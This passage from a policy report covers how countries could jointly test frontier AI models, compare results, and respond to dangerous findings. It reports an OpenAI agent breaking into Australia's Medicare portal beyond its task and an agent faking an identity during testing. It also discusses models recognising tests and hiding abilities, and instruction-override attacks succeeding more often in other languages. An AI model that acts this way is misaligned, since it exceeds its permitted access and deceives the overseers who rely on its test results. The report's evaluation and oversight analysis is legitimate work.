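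Finally, the members would need to agree on liability before testing starts. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with its partner, and in a consortium the developer, the evaluator and the builder of the test environment might be in three countries. Victims should not have to wait while these parties argue over who is at fault, so the members could share an insurance policy under which the insurer pays victims first and then recovers the money from whoever was responsible for the failed safeguard.

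Unlimited liability could drive small non-profit evaluators out of the work, but with no liability they would have less reason to be careful. One compromise is to cap an evaluator's liability and have the developer cover the rest. If the cap was $500,000 and an evaluator's mistake caused $5 million in damage, the developer would pay $4.5 million. The developer would then have a strong reason to inspect the evaluator's test environment before handing over a model without safeguards.

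## Making results comparable between countries

Countries can act together on a test result only if it means the same thing in each of them. Two teams can score the same model differently without either making a mistake, because a score depends on the testers' choices as well as on the model.

### Where the differences come from

Teams write different prompts, and models often do better when a prompt includes worked examples or asks for step-by-step reasoning. They also give the model different tools (such as a command line), translate the tasks into different languages, and grade the answers by different rules. The model itself may also differ slightly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* warns that companies hosting the same model can run it in ways that change its abilities, for example by storing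 its weights less precisely.

A model's score can depend heavily on how many attempts it is allowed. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a task each time it tries. A team that reports the average success rate will score it at 20%, while a team that allows ten attempts and counts any success will score it at about 89%. Both scores are correct, but the first measures how reliable the model is and the second what a persistent attacker could get from it.

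The government institutes in the Network have studied such differences in three joint exercises. They designed all three to improve methods and treated the scores as secondary.

### Three institutes test one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested Meta's open model Llama-3.1 405B on public benchmarks. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, gives the scores they obtained for school mathematics and for a reading test that includes unanswerable questions.

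| Institute | Mathematics | Reading | Prompt for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, later 96.2% | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

The teams shared their code and logs to find out why the mathematics scores differed. The causes were limits on the model's output length and differences in how the teams' software picked out the final answer. After they fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose by more than six points.

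The reading scores differed because the teams chose different prompts, and the American team spent extra time improving its own. The American and British results were 9.4 points apart, far more than their margins of error of 0.3 and 0.4 points, which account for chance but not for the choice of method.

The American institute also tested the model in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples in the prompts were always in English, which may have widened the gap. The teams concluded that they should settle their methods before testing, for instance by preregistering each experiment.

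### Ten languages

In the second exercise, in February 2025, nine Network members tested whether the safeguards of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, work equally well in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*). The 699 prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to make a model ignore its instructions, though testers used only part of the set in some languages. Singapore ran the tests in every language, a third AI model judged the responses, and people at the institutes checked its verdicts.

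Human graders judged one model's responses acceptable 85.1% of the time on average and the other's 73.7%. Safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English, but some gaps were much larger. In Japan's analysis, attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Attackers can exploit such weaknesses, sometimes by mixing languages in one prompt, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026).

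The AI judge disagreed with people on 18.9% of the Japanese responses, 15% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. Most often, it accepted a response that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. On one set of 400 Japanese prompts, people found 81 of a model's responses unacceptable. The judge accepted 40 of those 81 and rejected none that people found acceptable. A country that relied on the judge alone would have reported 10% unacceptable responses instead of 20%.

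The true disagreement may be larger, because the annotators could see the judge's verdicts and the name of the model. Japan's institute recommended hiding both.

Translation also changed what some prompts tested. One English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a more innocent word meaning "copy". Another prompt treated T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as protected by copyright, but the copyright had expired in Canada, where the institute was grading the Cantonese responses. Annotators also disagreed about similar answers. A French annotator thought one response gave usable instructions for disabling copyright protection, while an English annotator found it too vague.

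In a separate cybersecurity strand, the UK ran Mistral Large 800 times on hacking tasks in English and Korean, and 130,000 times on prompts from a French benchmark. This time the teams agreed on prompts and software beforehand. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) says this made the results quicker to review.

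### AI agents

The third exercise, in July 2025, covered agents, which use tools to carry out a task in several steps. Nine members took part, but not the United States. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reports that Singapore led tests for fraud and leaks of private information in nine languages, with 156 tasks in each. A larger closed model passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and a smaller open one passed 14% to 35%. Two AI judges were less reliable than the judge in the second exercise. One disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%.

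These pass rates mixed safety with skill. An agent failed if it helped a fraudster, refused a harmless task, or could not complete one. In Farsi, the agents sometimes passed because they did not follow a malicious instruction hidden in a file. Canada's institute suspected that they were bad at following such instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. France's institute recommended a separate pass rate for each kind of task. The French and Canadian chapters give different English pass rates for the larger model, 60% and 57%, perhaps because the two institutes handled unclear cases differently.

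In the cybersecurity strand, the UK, Australia and the EU gave two open models 119 hacking tasks from two benchmarks. They allowed ten attempts at each task and changed one setting at a time:

- The choice of benchmark had the largest effect by far. Changing the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect.
- Doubling the amount of text that a model could process per task produced almost no extra successes, though a stronger model might have made better use of it.
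- On one benchmark, the models solved about half the tasks in some attempts but not in others, so a single attempt would have been a poor guide.
- More randomness in the output hurt one model and not the other. The statistical analysis identifies Model E as the sensitive one, but the closing recommendations name Model F, apparently by mistake.

Faulty test environments may also have lowered the scores. Seah and colleagues found signs of technical faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one task, four of ten attempts failed because the instructions gave the wrong file name.

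*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined who did what in the three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models, and there is no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any of the three. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring tools. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the people best placed to notice the judges' errors had little control over the judges. Many of the languages also have no run by a second institute to compare with Singapore's.

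As of November 2026, Adan and colleagues had found no later published exercise. None of the three covered biological or chemical weapons.

### What the Network agreed

The Network's best-practice document of July 2026 covers automated evaluations, in which software or another AI model grades the answers. It recommends that evaluators first define what they want to measure and why. They should then choose benchmarks that measure it, are neither too easy nor too hard, and contain questions the model is unlikely to have seen in training.

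According to the Network, evaluators should always grade the models they compare by the same rules, but whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on their purpose. If they want to measure what each model can do, a shared prompt can be misleading, because one that works well for one model but poorly for another will make the second look weaker than it is.

Evaluators need to avoid tuning their prompts to the questions that produce the final score. The document suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% of the set for improving prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final test. These percentages are a rule of thumb, since the number of questions in each part matters more.

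The document also recommends running each question several times, reporting margins of error, keeping complete logs and recording who hosted the model. It says evaluators should compare a sample of an AI judge's grades with human grades, and start with small runs to catch faults.

The guidance does not explain how to build new tests or interpret results. It also leaves out tests of safeguards, of how models tend to behave, and of how much they help people carry out a task, and it refers evaluators elsewhere for most of the problems specific to testing agents. A consortium would need many of the omitted tests, such as studies of whether a model helps beginners make a weapon.

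### What remained open

The document builds on UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026). Members agreed that evaluations need clear objectives, repeatable methods, suitable settings and quality checks. They also agreed that evaluators should report each evaluation separately, make the main findings easy to understand, estimate uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls this consensus "preliminary". The points are so general that the American and British teams could have followed all of them and still produced reading scores nine points apart.

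The statement also listed five open questions. By the July meeting in Seoul, individual institutes had published papers on three of them, according to AISI.

| Question left open in February | Answer proposed by July |
|---|---|
| Should evaluators start from a theory of how harm would occur? | None announced |
| What should they test first when resources are limited? | France: whatever could change a decision, starting with quick tests |
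| What should they share? | Canada: as much as possible, except details that would aid misuse or spoil a test |
| How flexible should report templates be? | None announced |
| How should they test whole AI systems, not just models? | Singapore: in realistic environments, judging how the system reaches a result as well as the result |

Each paper gives one institute's view, not a joint position. The gap on report templates matters more now that governments and companies have promised a common evaluation framework, which they did in Paris in November. The Network has also not settled whether using cheaper versions of tests is good practice. It plans to work next on guidance for testing agents.

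### Is the gap larger than chance?

Suppose two institutes each test Heron, the imagined model from earlier, on 200 hacking tasks drawn separately from the same large pool. One finds a success rate of 40% and the other 50%. The standard error measures how much a success rate would typically vary if the institute drew different tasks. For a success rate *p* on *n* tasks, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives 3.46 percentage points for the first institute and 3.54 for the second. The standard error of the gap between the two success rates is √(3.46² + 3.54²), or 4.95 points.

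The ten-point gap is therefore about 2.02 standard errors, just above the 1.96 beyond which researchers often treat a gap as more than chance. If the two institutes' methods were equivalent, a gap at least this large would appear about 4% of the time. With 100 tasks each, the standard error would be seven points and the gap would be 1.43 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time.

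The three-part split makes differences harder to detect. If each institute kept 30% of its 200 tasks for the final test, 60 would count, and the gap would be only 1.1 standard errors.

These calculations also assume that the result on each task is independent, but tasks often resemble one another. Suppose the 200 tasks consist of 40 software flaws with five versions of each. If a model that can exploit one version can always exploit the other four, each institute has only 40 independent results. The standard error of the gap would rise from 4.95 to 11.1 points, and the gap would be 0.9 standard errors.

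Similar tasks usually overlap only partly. If the tasks come in groups of *m* and results within a group have a correlation of *r*, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*). With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, it grows by a factor of √3 to 8.6 points, so the gap is 1.2 standard errors. Even with 200 tasks each, the institutes could not rule out chance as the explanation for the gap.

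More attempts at the same tasks would not solve this problem. Ten attempts at each of 40 tasks give 400 results, but they are still a weak guide to how the model would do on new tasks. In the third joint exercise, uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

Using the same tasks in both countries helps more when the aim is to compare methods. Suppose both institutes use the same 200 varied tasks and get the same result on 160. Of the other 40, Heron succeeds at 30 only at the second institute and at 10 only at the first. The gap is still ten points, but its standard error falls to 3.1 points because differences in difficulty between tasks largely cancel out. The gap is therefore 3.2 standard errors, and the teams can look for its cause in those 40 tasks.

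### Errors that every team can share

Institutes can also agree on a wrong answer. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes reproducibility (getting the same result from the same data, code and conditions) from two kinds of validity. A result has internal validity if it is true in the test setting, and external validity if it is a good guide to what happens outside that setting. A shared procedure can improve reproducibility without improving either kind of validity.

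Institutes can agree on a score that is too high if the test questions have leaked. Suppose Heron can solve 40% of a certain kind of problem but has memorised the answers to 30% of the test questions from its training data. It will get all of those right and 40% of the rest, for a total of 58%. Every institute that uses the test will find roughly the same inflated score. The Network recommends keeping questions or answers private and turning off internet access unless a task needs it, since models may look up the answers. An institute could also write new questions of similar difficulty and see whether the score falls.

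Testers may also put too little effort into drawing out a model's abilities. If all three institutes in the 2024 pilot had used Britain's prompt, they would probably have agreed on a reading score of about 73 and missed the nine extra points that the American prompt revealed. If the test had measured a dangerous ability, all three countries would have underestimated the risk. Paskov and colleagues give a similar example, in which Meta tested whether Llama 3 would comply with harmful requests but not what it would do after someone had cheaply retrained it to remove its safeguards. A consortium could ask each team for one score from a common prompt, to allow fair comparison, and another from its best effort within an agreed budget, to give a better idea of the danger.

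Models that recognise a test are harder to deal with. In the third exercise, an agent created a fake identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, but described the task as a simulation. Nobody knows whether it would have refused if it had believed the task was real. A model might also behave better in a test than in ordinary use, which would hide a danger. A model's output does not always show that it has recognised a test, and the Network considers measuring unstated recognition an open research problem.

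Seah and colleagues recommend more realistic tools, partly because models can tell they are being tested when a simulation is obvious. However, if every country used the same test environment, a model that learned to recognise it could mislead them all at once. Institutes could reduce this risk by varying details such as company names and file layouts while keeping the difficulty and grading the same.

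### Remedies from measurement science

Laboratories that test blood or drinking water have similar problems, and they can check their equipment on a reference sample whose composition other laboratories have already established. A consortium could do the same with a *reference model*, a fixed open model whose score on each test several institutes have measured. Each institute would test it alongside every new model. If an institute measured 44% for a reference model that should score 50%, its staff would look for a fault before publishing anything. Llama-3.1 served much the same purpose in the pilot, where the teams found the faults because Singapore's mathematics score for it was low.

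The institute should not simply add six points to the new model's score, because a fault can affect two models differently. The consortium also has to replace a reference model with a stronger one once tests become so hard that the model fails nearly every task, because its scores are then of little use for checking an institute's methods.

*Blind repeats* check whether an institute is consistent. A coordinator could send it the same model twice under different names, or mix responses that its staff have already graded into a new batch. Staff who do not know which items are repeats cannot adjust their grades to match. The third exercise took a step towards blind grading by keeping the AI judges' verdicts off the main sheet that human annotators used. Hiding a model's identity would be harder, because its style may reveal it.

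In a *comparison between laboratories*, several institutes test the same model using the same written procedure. Suppose five institutes do this with Heron and get average scores of 44%, 46%, 50%, 51% and 54%. Repeated runs within each institute have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of one point, but the institutes' averages have a standard deviation of four points. An institute that looked only at its own repeats would think its result was about four times as precise as it is. If a capability threshold were 50% and the institute found 53%, it would wrongly conclude that the model was clearly above the threshold.

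Having five institutes test the same model is expensive, and a developer may not allow it for an unreleased model. A consortium could regularly run these comparisons on open models, measure how much the institutes' results differ, and add that spread to the margin of error whenever only one institute can test a model. That margin would be provisional, because results may differ more for stronger models that respond more to good prompting.

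## From a dangerous finding to a joint response

In 2023, Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw little work on what developers should do after discovering an unexpected danger, or on who should coordinate them. These gaps matter more now that governments have called for agreed thresholds and early warning.

### Six steps and who could control them

A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which members have agreed to take a precaution or consult one another. If Heron, the imagined model from earlier examples, crossed the threshold for cyberattack, a full response would have six steps.

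| Step | What happens | Who could control it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | A second team tests the model | Consortium, if the developer gives access |
| Private notice | The developer receives the evidence | Evaluator |
| Notice to governments | The home government learns of the danger, then other governments | Developer, evaluator or consortium |
| Warning to other developers | Rivals learn which ability to look for in their own models | Consortium |
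| Decision | Somebody allows, restricts or stops the model | Developer, or a regulator with legal power |
| Publication | The public learns what happened | Consortium, after consulting the developer and governments |

The steps don't have to happen in this order. Heron's developer can take precautions after the first alarm, for example by limiting which staff use the model, and the second team needs the developer's cooperation anyway. Governments and rival developers can do less with an unconfirmed result, so it makes sense for them to wait for confirmation unless the model is already attacking something or is about to go on sale.

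Control matters most when someone has a reason to delay. A developer can delay the second test by withholding access, and a government can keep a finding secret while it repairs its own systems. Default deadlines would limit both kinds of delay. For instance, the evaluator could tell the developer's government about the finding if the developer had not done so within three days, and the consortium could publish it after 90 days unless its members accepted written reasons for waiting.

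Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that responses to a dangerous finding should include options other than pausing. Instead of rejecting a model outright, a developer could add safeguards, restrict the model to fewer users or protect its weights better.

### False alarms and missed dangers

If dangerous models are rare, many of the alarms from even a good test will be false. Suppose a consortium tests 40 models, two of which are dangerous, and its test catches 90% of dangerous models and clears 95% of safe ones. On average it will flag 1.8 dangerous models (90% of 2) and 1.9 safe ones (5% of 38), so about half the alarms are false.

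The consortium could require a second positive result from an independent, equally accurate test. Both tests would flag a dangerous model 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and a safe one 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). That gives 1.62 true alarms and about 0.1 false ones, so about 94% of alarms would be true. But the consortium would miss 19% of dangerous models instead of 10%.

| What counts as an alarm | Share of alarms that are true | Share of dangerous models missed |
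|---|---|---|
| A positive result on a single test | 49% | 10% |
| Positive results on both of two tests | 94% | 19% |
| A positive result on either of two tests | 35% | 1% |
| Positive results on two of three tests | 88% | 3% |

The two-of-three rule would also settle disagreements like the one between Heron's two cyber teams, but it takes about 84 tests, because two teams have to test all 40 models and a third has to test the four or so on which they disagree. Retesting only the models that fail the first test takes about 44.

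These figures assume that the tests make their mistakes independently. If a shared grading fault causes half of each test's false alarms, the second test will repeat those false alarms, and only about 62% of confirmed alarms will be true. If the tests shared every flaw, the second test would only add delay, because half the confirmed alarms would still be false.

Shared blind spots are worse, because a model that recognises both tests and hides its ability will pass both. If both tests missed exactly the same dangerous models, the consortium would miss 10% of all dangerous models under every rule in the table, though its members might believe they were missing only 1%. The second team should therefore use different tasks and software, and write its own prompts.

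The consortium could also require stronger evidence for more disruptive responses. One positive result could be enough for a minor, reversible precaution such as a two-week delay, while a warning to every developer would need confirmation.

### How a warning reached Australia

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models, and its task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it hacked the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

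OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of evaluation and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned the news nine days after the email was sent.

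The whole process took about 92 days. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, at least 29 more before it told Australia, and another nine inside the Australian government. A reporting deadline would have shortened only the 29 days. Live monitoring of agents might have removed most of the first 54 days, and a direct emergency contact might have removed most of the last nine.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He also described the breach in a speech at the UN (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, so the delay may have done little direct harm. But a company could also delay disclosing a more serious breach.

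### The cryptographic weaknesses

Anthropic and OpenAI went directly to a government with a finding that affects far more people. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on 5 December, they disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They say they told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact discovery dates, so outsiders cannot check how quickly they reported the weaknesses.

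The discoveries became public on 2 December, when three US agencies announced that findings by AI companies affected some cryptography in use but did not "present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The National Security Agency (NSA) also urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that eight technology companies supported a faster move, but that the NSA did not specify which systems were affected.

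The government's encryption warnings caused confusion. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to adopt new algorithms quickly. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that the government should brief cryptographers and let them speak, and that NIST, the civilian standards agency, should speak for it publicly instead of the NSA. Citing Reuters, he adds that the NSA has stopped AI cryptography research at the labs and proposed rules for future work.

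Some secrecy is defensible, because naming a weak algorithm would show attackers where to look before anyone had replaced it. But banks and hospitals around the world also rely on cryptography, and the joint statement names no other government that the companies told. Knowing first also gave the US government influence over later steps, including what the companies published.

A consortium could agree in advance on which governments to tell next and how soon. Each extra recipient would add some risk of a leak. If each of twenty governments had an independent 2% chance of leaking the finding, the chance of at least one leak would be about 33%. The first message could therefore give the systems to replace and a deadline, but leave out how the attack works.

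### Reporting incidents

Incident reports can help the victims of an accident and prevent similar accidents. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) says that AI companies should tell one another about near-misses, among other things, so that they do not repeat each other's mistakes. Frontier Model Forum members already have a voluntary information-sharing arrangement, but Felstead found very few public details of how it works.

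A consortium could ask for two reports. The first, due within the 24-hour limit suggested earlier for accidents during tests, would cover only what happened, which systems were involved, whether the danger continued and whom to call. The second, due perhaps a month later, would explain the cause and why existing monitoring missed it. The consortium could also keep a list of emergency contacts in each country, so that reports don't end up in a public inbox as OpenAI's email did. It could send these contacts test messages twice a year.

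### Coordinated pausing

Sharing a warning does not commit other developers to do anything. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a stronger response called *coordinated pausing*, which Felstead describes in five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, pauses work on similar models and publishes no related research.
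3. Other developers learn of the danger and pause work on their own similar models.
4. During the pause, researchers study the capability and developers put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only once they have met agreed safety thresholds.

The main argument for pausing together is that a developer that pauses alone falls behind its rivals, which gives it a reason to interpret doubtful results favourably. If its rivals had to stop too, it would lose much less by being honest about them. However, a developer that was already behind could then gain by raising an alarm that stopped the leader. The parties would also have to agree on which models count as "similar", probably before they understood the danger.

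If every alarm in the example of 40 models stopped all developers for six weeks, the 1.9 false alarms would cause more than 11 weeks of needless pauses. Requiring a second independent positive result before pausing would cut this to about four days on average.

Alaga and Schuett discuss four versions of the scheme, and Felstead assesses the risk that each would break US competition law:

- In voluntary pausing, developers make no commitments but face public pressure to stop. This carries little legal risk, because there is no agreement between competitors.
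- In a pausing agreement, developers sign a contract to have a third party test their models, to tell one another about failures and to pause. Felstead considers the risk substantial.
- With a mutual auditor, each developer makes a separate contract with the same auditor and promises to pause if its own model or a rival's fails. This is still risky, because one company's failure reduces another's output, but independent and objective tests would make it easier to defend.
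- Under pausing requirements, the law orders developers to stop. Obeying such a law does not violate competition law.

### The competition-law problem

The US Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to restrict output as illegal in itself, without weighing its benefits. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A joint pause looks like a restriction of output, since the companies would be agreeing to supply fewer models or supply them later.

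The Supreme Court made an exception for college sport, applying the rule of reason because teams cannot offer a contest without common rules. Felstead thinks that companies using a mutual auditor could try a similar argument. But even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a benefit. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of experts' views, argues that a Supreme Court decision about engineers may prevent agencies from weighing other kinds of benefit against harm to competition.

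The issue reached the courts in September 2026. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports a claim that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption.

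Most of the experts who answered the Chamber of Commerce also opposed an exemption. Many preferred official guidance, such as letters in which the Justice Department reviews a planned arrangement. Guidance would not remove all the risk, because businesses and individuals bring most US antitrust suits and could still sue. Miller is more optimistic, arguing in *4 Paths to AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have several legal routes for joint safety work.

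A consortium could lower the risk by sending every developer the same warning, leaving out prices and release plans, and letting each developer decide for itself what to do. Only a regulator with legal power would order a joint pause.

### Making market access depend on compliance

If only some countries order a pause, developers can continue in the others. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies. It would check whether a country had adopted minimum safety standards and could enforce them. Certified countries could then ban imports of products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and stop selling those countries specialised chips.

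International shipping works in a similar way. The International Maritime Organization audits states but cannot punish them. But other countries use its findings, and they can detain ships from a state that falls short or refuse them entry to port.

Trager and colleagues suggest making these trade restrictions a condition of certification. Countries usually prefer to leave punishing a rule-breaker to others. If each country had already written the restrictions into its own law, they would apply unless somebody made the political effort to block them.

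The scheme depends on large markets taking part. Suppose a country's AI companies earn $10 billion a year abroad and would save $2 billion a year under lax rules. If certified countries account for 70% of those foreign sales, losing certification would cost the companies $7 billion a year. If the largest markets left the scheme and the share fell to 15%, the loss would be only $1.5 billion, less than the companies would save under lax rules. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a few important markets could lead others to leave.

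Countries would also need to agree on what they are certifying. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that the twenty jurisdictions cover similar subjects but differ in almost everything else. Only the European Union and South Korea both define the models they regulate and set a numerical threshold. Trager and colleagues expect that export controls would also have to develop further, because customs officers cannot stop software at a border.

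Certification is also too slow for an emergency, since it covers how a country regulates AI in general. Individual governments can act faster. After an airliner crashed in the Sinai desert in 2015, Britain stopped all flights between Britain and the Egyptian airport the plane had left from. A country could similarly suspend one AI model and leave the exporting country's certificate in place.

### Labels, insurance and procurement

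Softer measures, such as labels, need less agreement between states. Trager and colleagues point out that wood with a sustainability label can sell for more because customers trust its origin. A label for tested AI models would work less well against societal-scale risks, because a company choosing a model cares whether the model will damage its own business, while most of the harm from an epidemic would fall on other people.

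Insurance gives developers a more direct reason to act. If a model has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss, insurance priced at the expected loss costs about $10 million a year. A test that raised the estimate to 3% would raise the price to $30 million, and the developer could save money by fixing the problem. But insurers cap what they pay. With a $1 billion cap, a $500 billion catastrophe costs the insurer no more than a $1 billion accident, so the premium hardly reflects the worst outcomes.

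Governments can also refuse to buy untested models. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that Scale AI, a company that sells model testing, has proposed that governments set standards for the frontier models they use. A procurement contract could let a government stop using a model within hours of a confirmed finding, which makes it the most useful of the three measures in an emergency. But if governments provide 5% of a developer's revenue, the other 95% is unaffected, and the developer can keep using the model internally.

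### Whether to advise or to block

Critics of a purely advisory consortium can point to the Belfer study described earlier, which found few public signs that developers act on outside findings. Developers are more likely to follow advice when ignoring it would hurt them. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their switch to post-quantum cryptography by years, to the first half of 2027, when the weaknesses threatened their own systems too. A developer has less reason to delay a profitable model when most of the harm would fall on other people.

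The objection to a consortium that can block models is that developers would hide dangers from it. Suppose a block would cost a developer $500 million, and a hidden danger has a 20% chance of coming to light. Hiding the danger is cheaper on average unless the penalty for concealment exceeds $2.5 billion. If an honest report to an advisory body cost only $20 million in extra safeguards, the penalty would only need to exceed $100 million.

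If better access, with evaluators inside the company, raised the chance of discovery to 80%, the penalty needed to support a blocking power would fall to $625 million. A developer could still avoid having to lie by never looking for the danger, or by looking carelessly. A body with the power to block would therefore have to choose the tests and the testers itself.

Developers may also withhold information from an evaluator that has no power over them. METR could not block any of Anthropic's models, but the company still made the redactions described earlier, because developers have trade secrets to protect whatever powers the evaluator has.

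The most practical arrangement is probably for the consortium to test and warn while national regulators keep the power to block. Trager and colleagues also leave enforcement to national regulators, partly because countries with leading AI companies would worry less about losing secrets. Developers might still hide a danger to avoid a block, so regulators would need to punish concealment much more heavily than a danger reported promptly. The consortium could also require a written reply to each confirmed finding within 30 days and publish the names of developers and regulators that did not reply.

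## Working with national evaluators

Governments already do some of the testing that a consortium would need, and they are unlikely to give that work up. A consortium would therefore have to share it with national evaluators, which differ greatly in legal power, funding and independence.

### The main evaluators in late 2026

The UK AI Security Institute grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and was the first body of its kind, according to the country's AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*. It tests models before and after release but has no legal power over their developers. In October 2026 the minister told companies not to release a system whose risks they could not adequately control, as the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports, but the institute could not have enforced this.

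Its US counterpart, CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The name changed because the federal government adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI, though some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. The center also relies on voluntary agreements with developers. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Anthropic and OpenAI had already renegotiated their existing agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

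In April 2026, the White House removed the centre's new director after four days in the job, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Senator Budd's office (2026) raised reports of the ban in a letter to White House officials Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross. In October, the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news site The Information. Some observers think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and prominence. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the industry, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports.

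The EU AI Office is a regulator as well as an evaluator, so it has powers that the other two lack.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI (now CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power over developers | None | None | Can demand information and safety measures, and impose fines |
| Budget | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan spread over two years | €46.5 million to set up (2024 figure) |
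| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of the UK institute's staff | Includes a unit for AI safety |
| Access to models | Voluntary, often before release | Voluntary, often before release | Can require access for an evaluation |

The British staff number and annual budget come from the UK AI Security Institute, and the extra £120 million from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). ABC News puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, while Transformer puts the British budget at almost six times the American one. Both are about right, depending on which American figure is used. At $1.30 to the pound, £66 million is about $86 million, which is 8.6 times the American centre's regular $10 million and 5.7 times the $15 million it had in 2026 with half of the loan.

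Money seems to affect what the two bodies find. Transformer notes that the developers' documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. But CAISI may have reported some privately.

The table leaves out smaller institutes, for which figures are scarcer and older. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes Japan's institute as close to the British and American model, with no regulatory powers. Singapore gave the job to an existing research centre, which had received $37 million in 2022. Canada budgeted C$50 million for a new institute. South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 inside a state electronics research organisation. France created a body in early 2025 to coordinate existing public laboratories and agencies.

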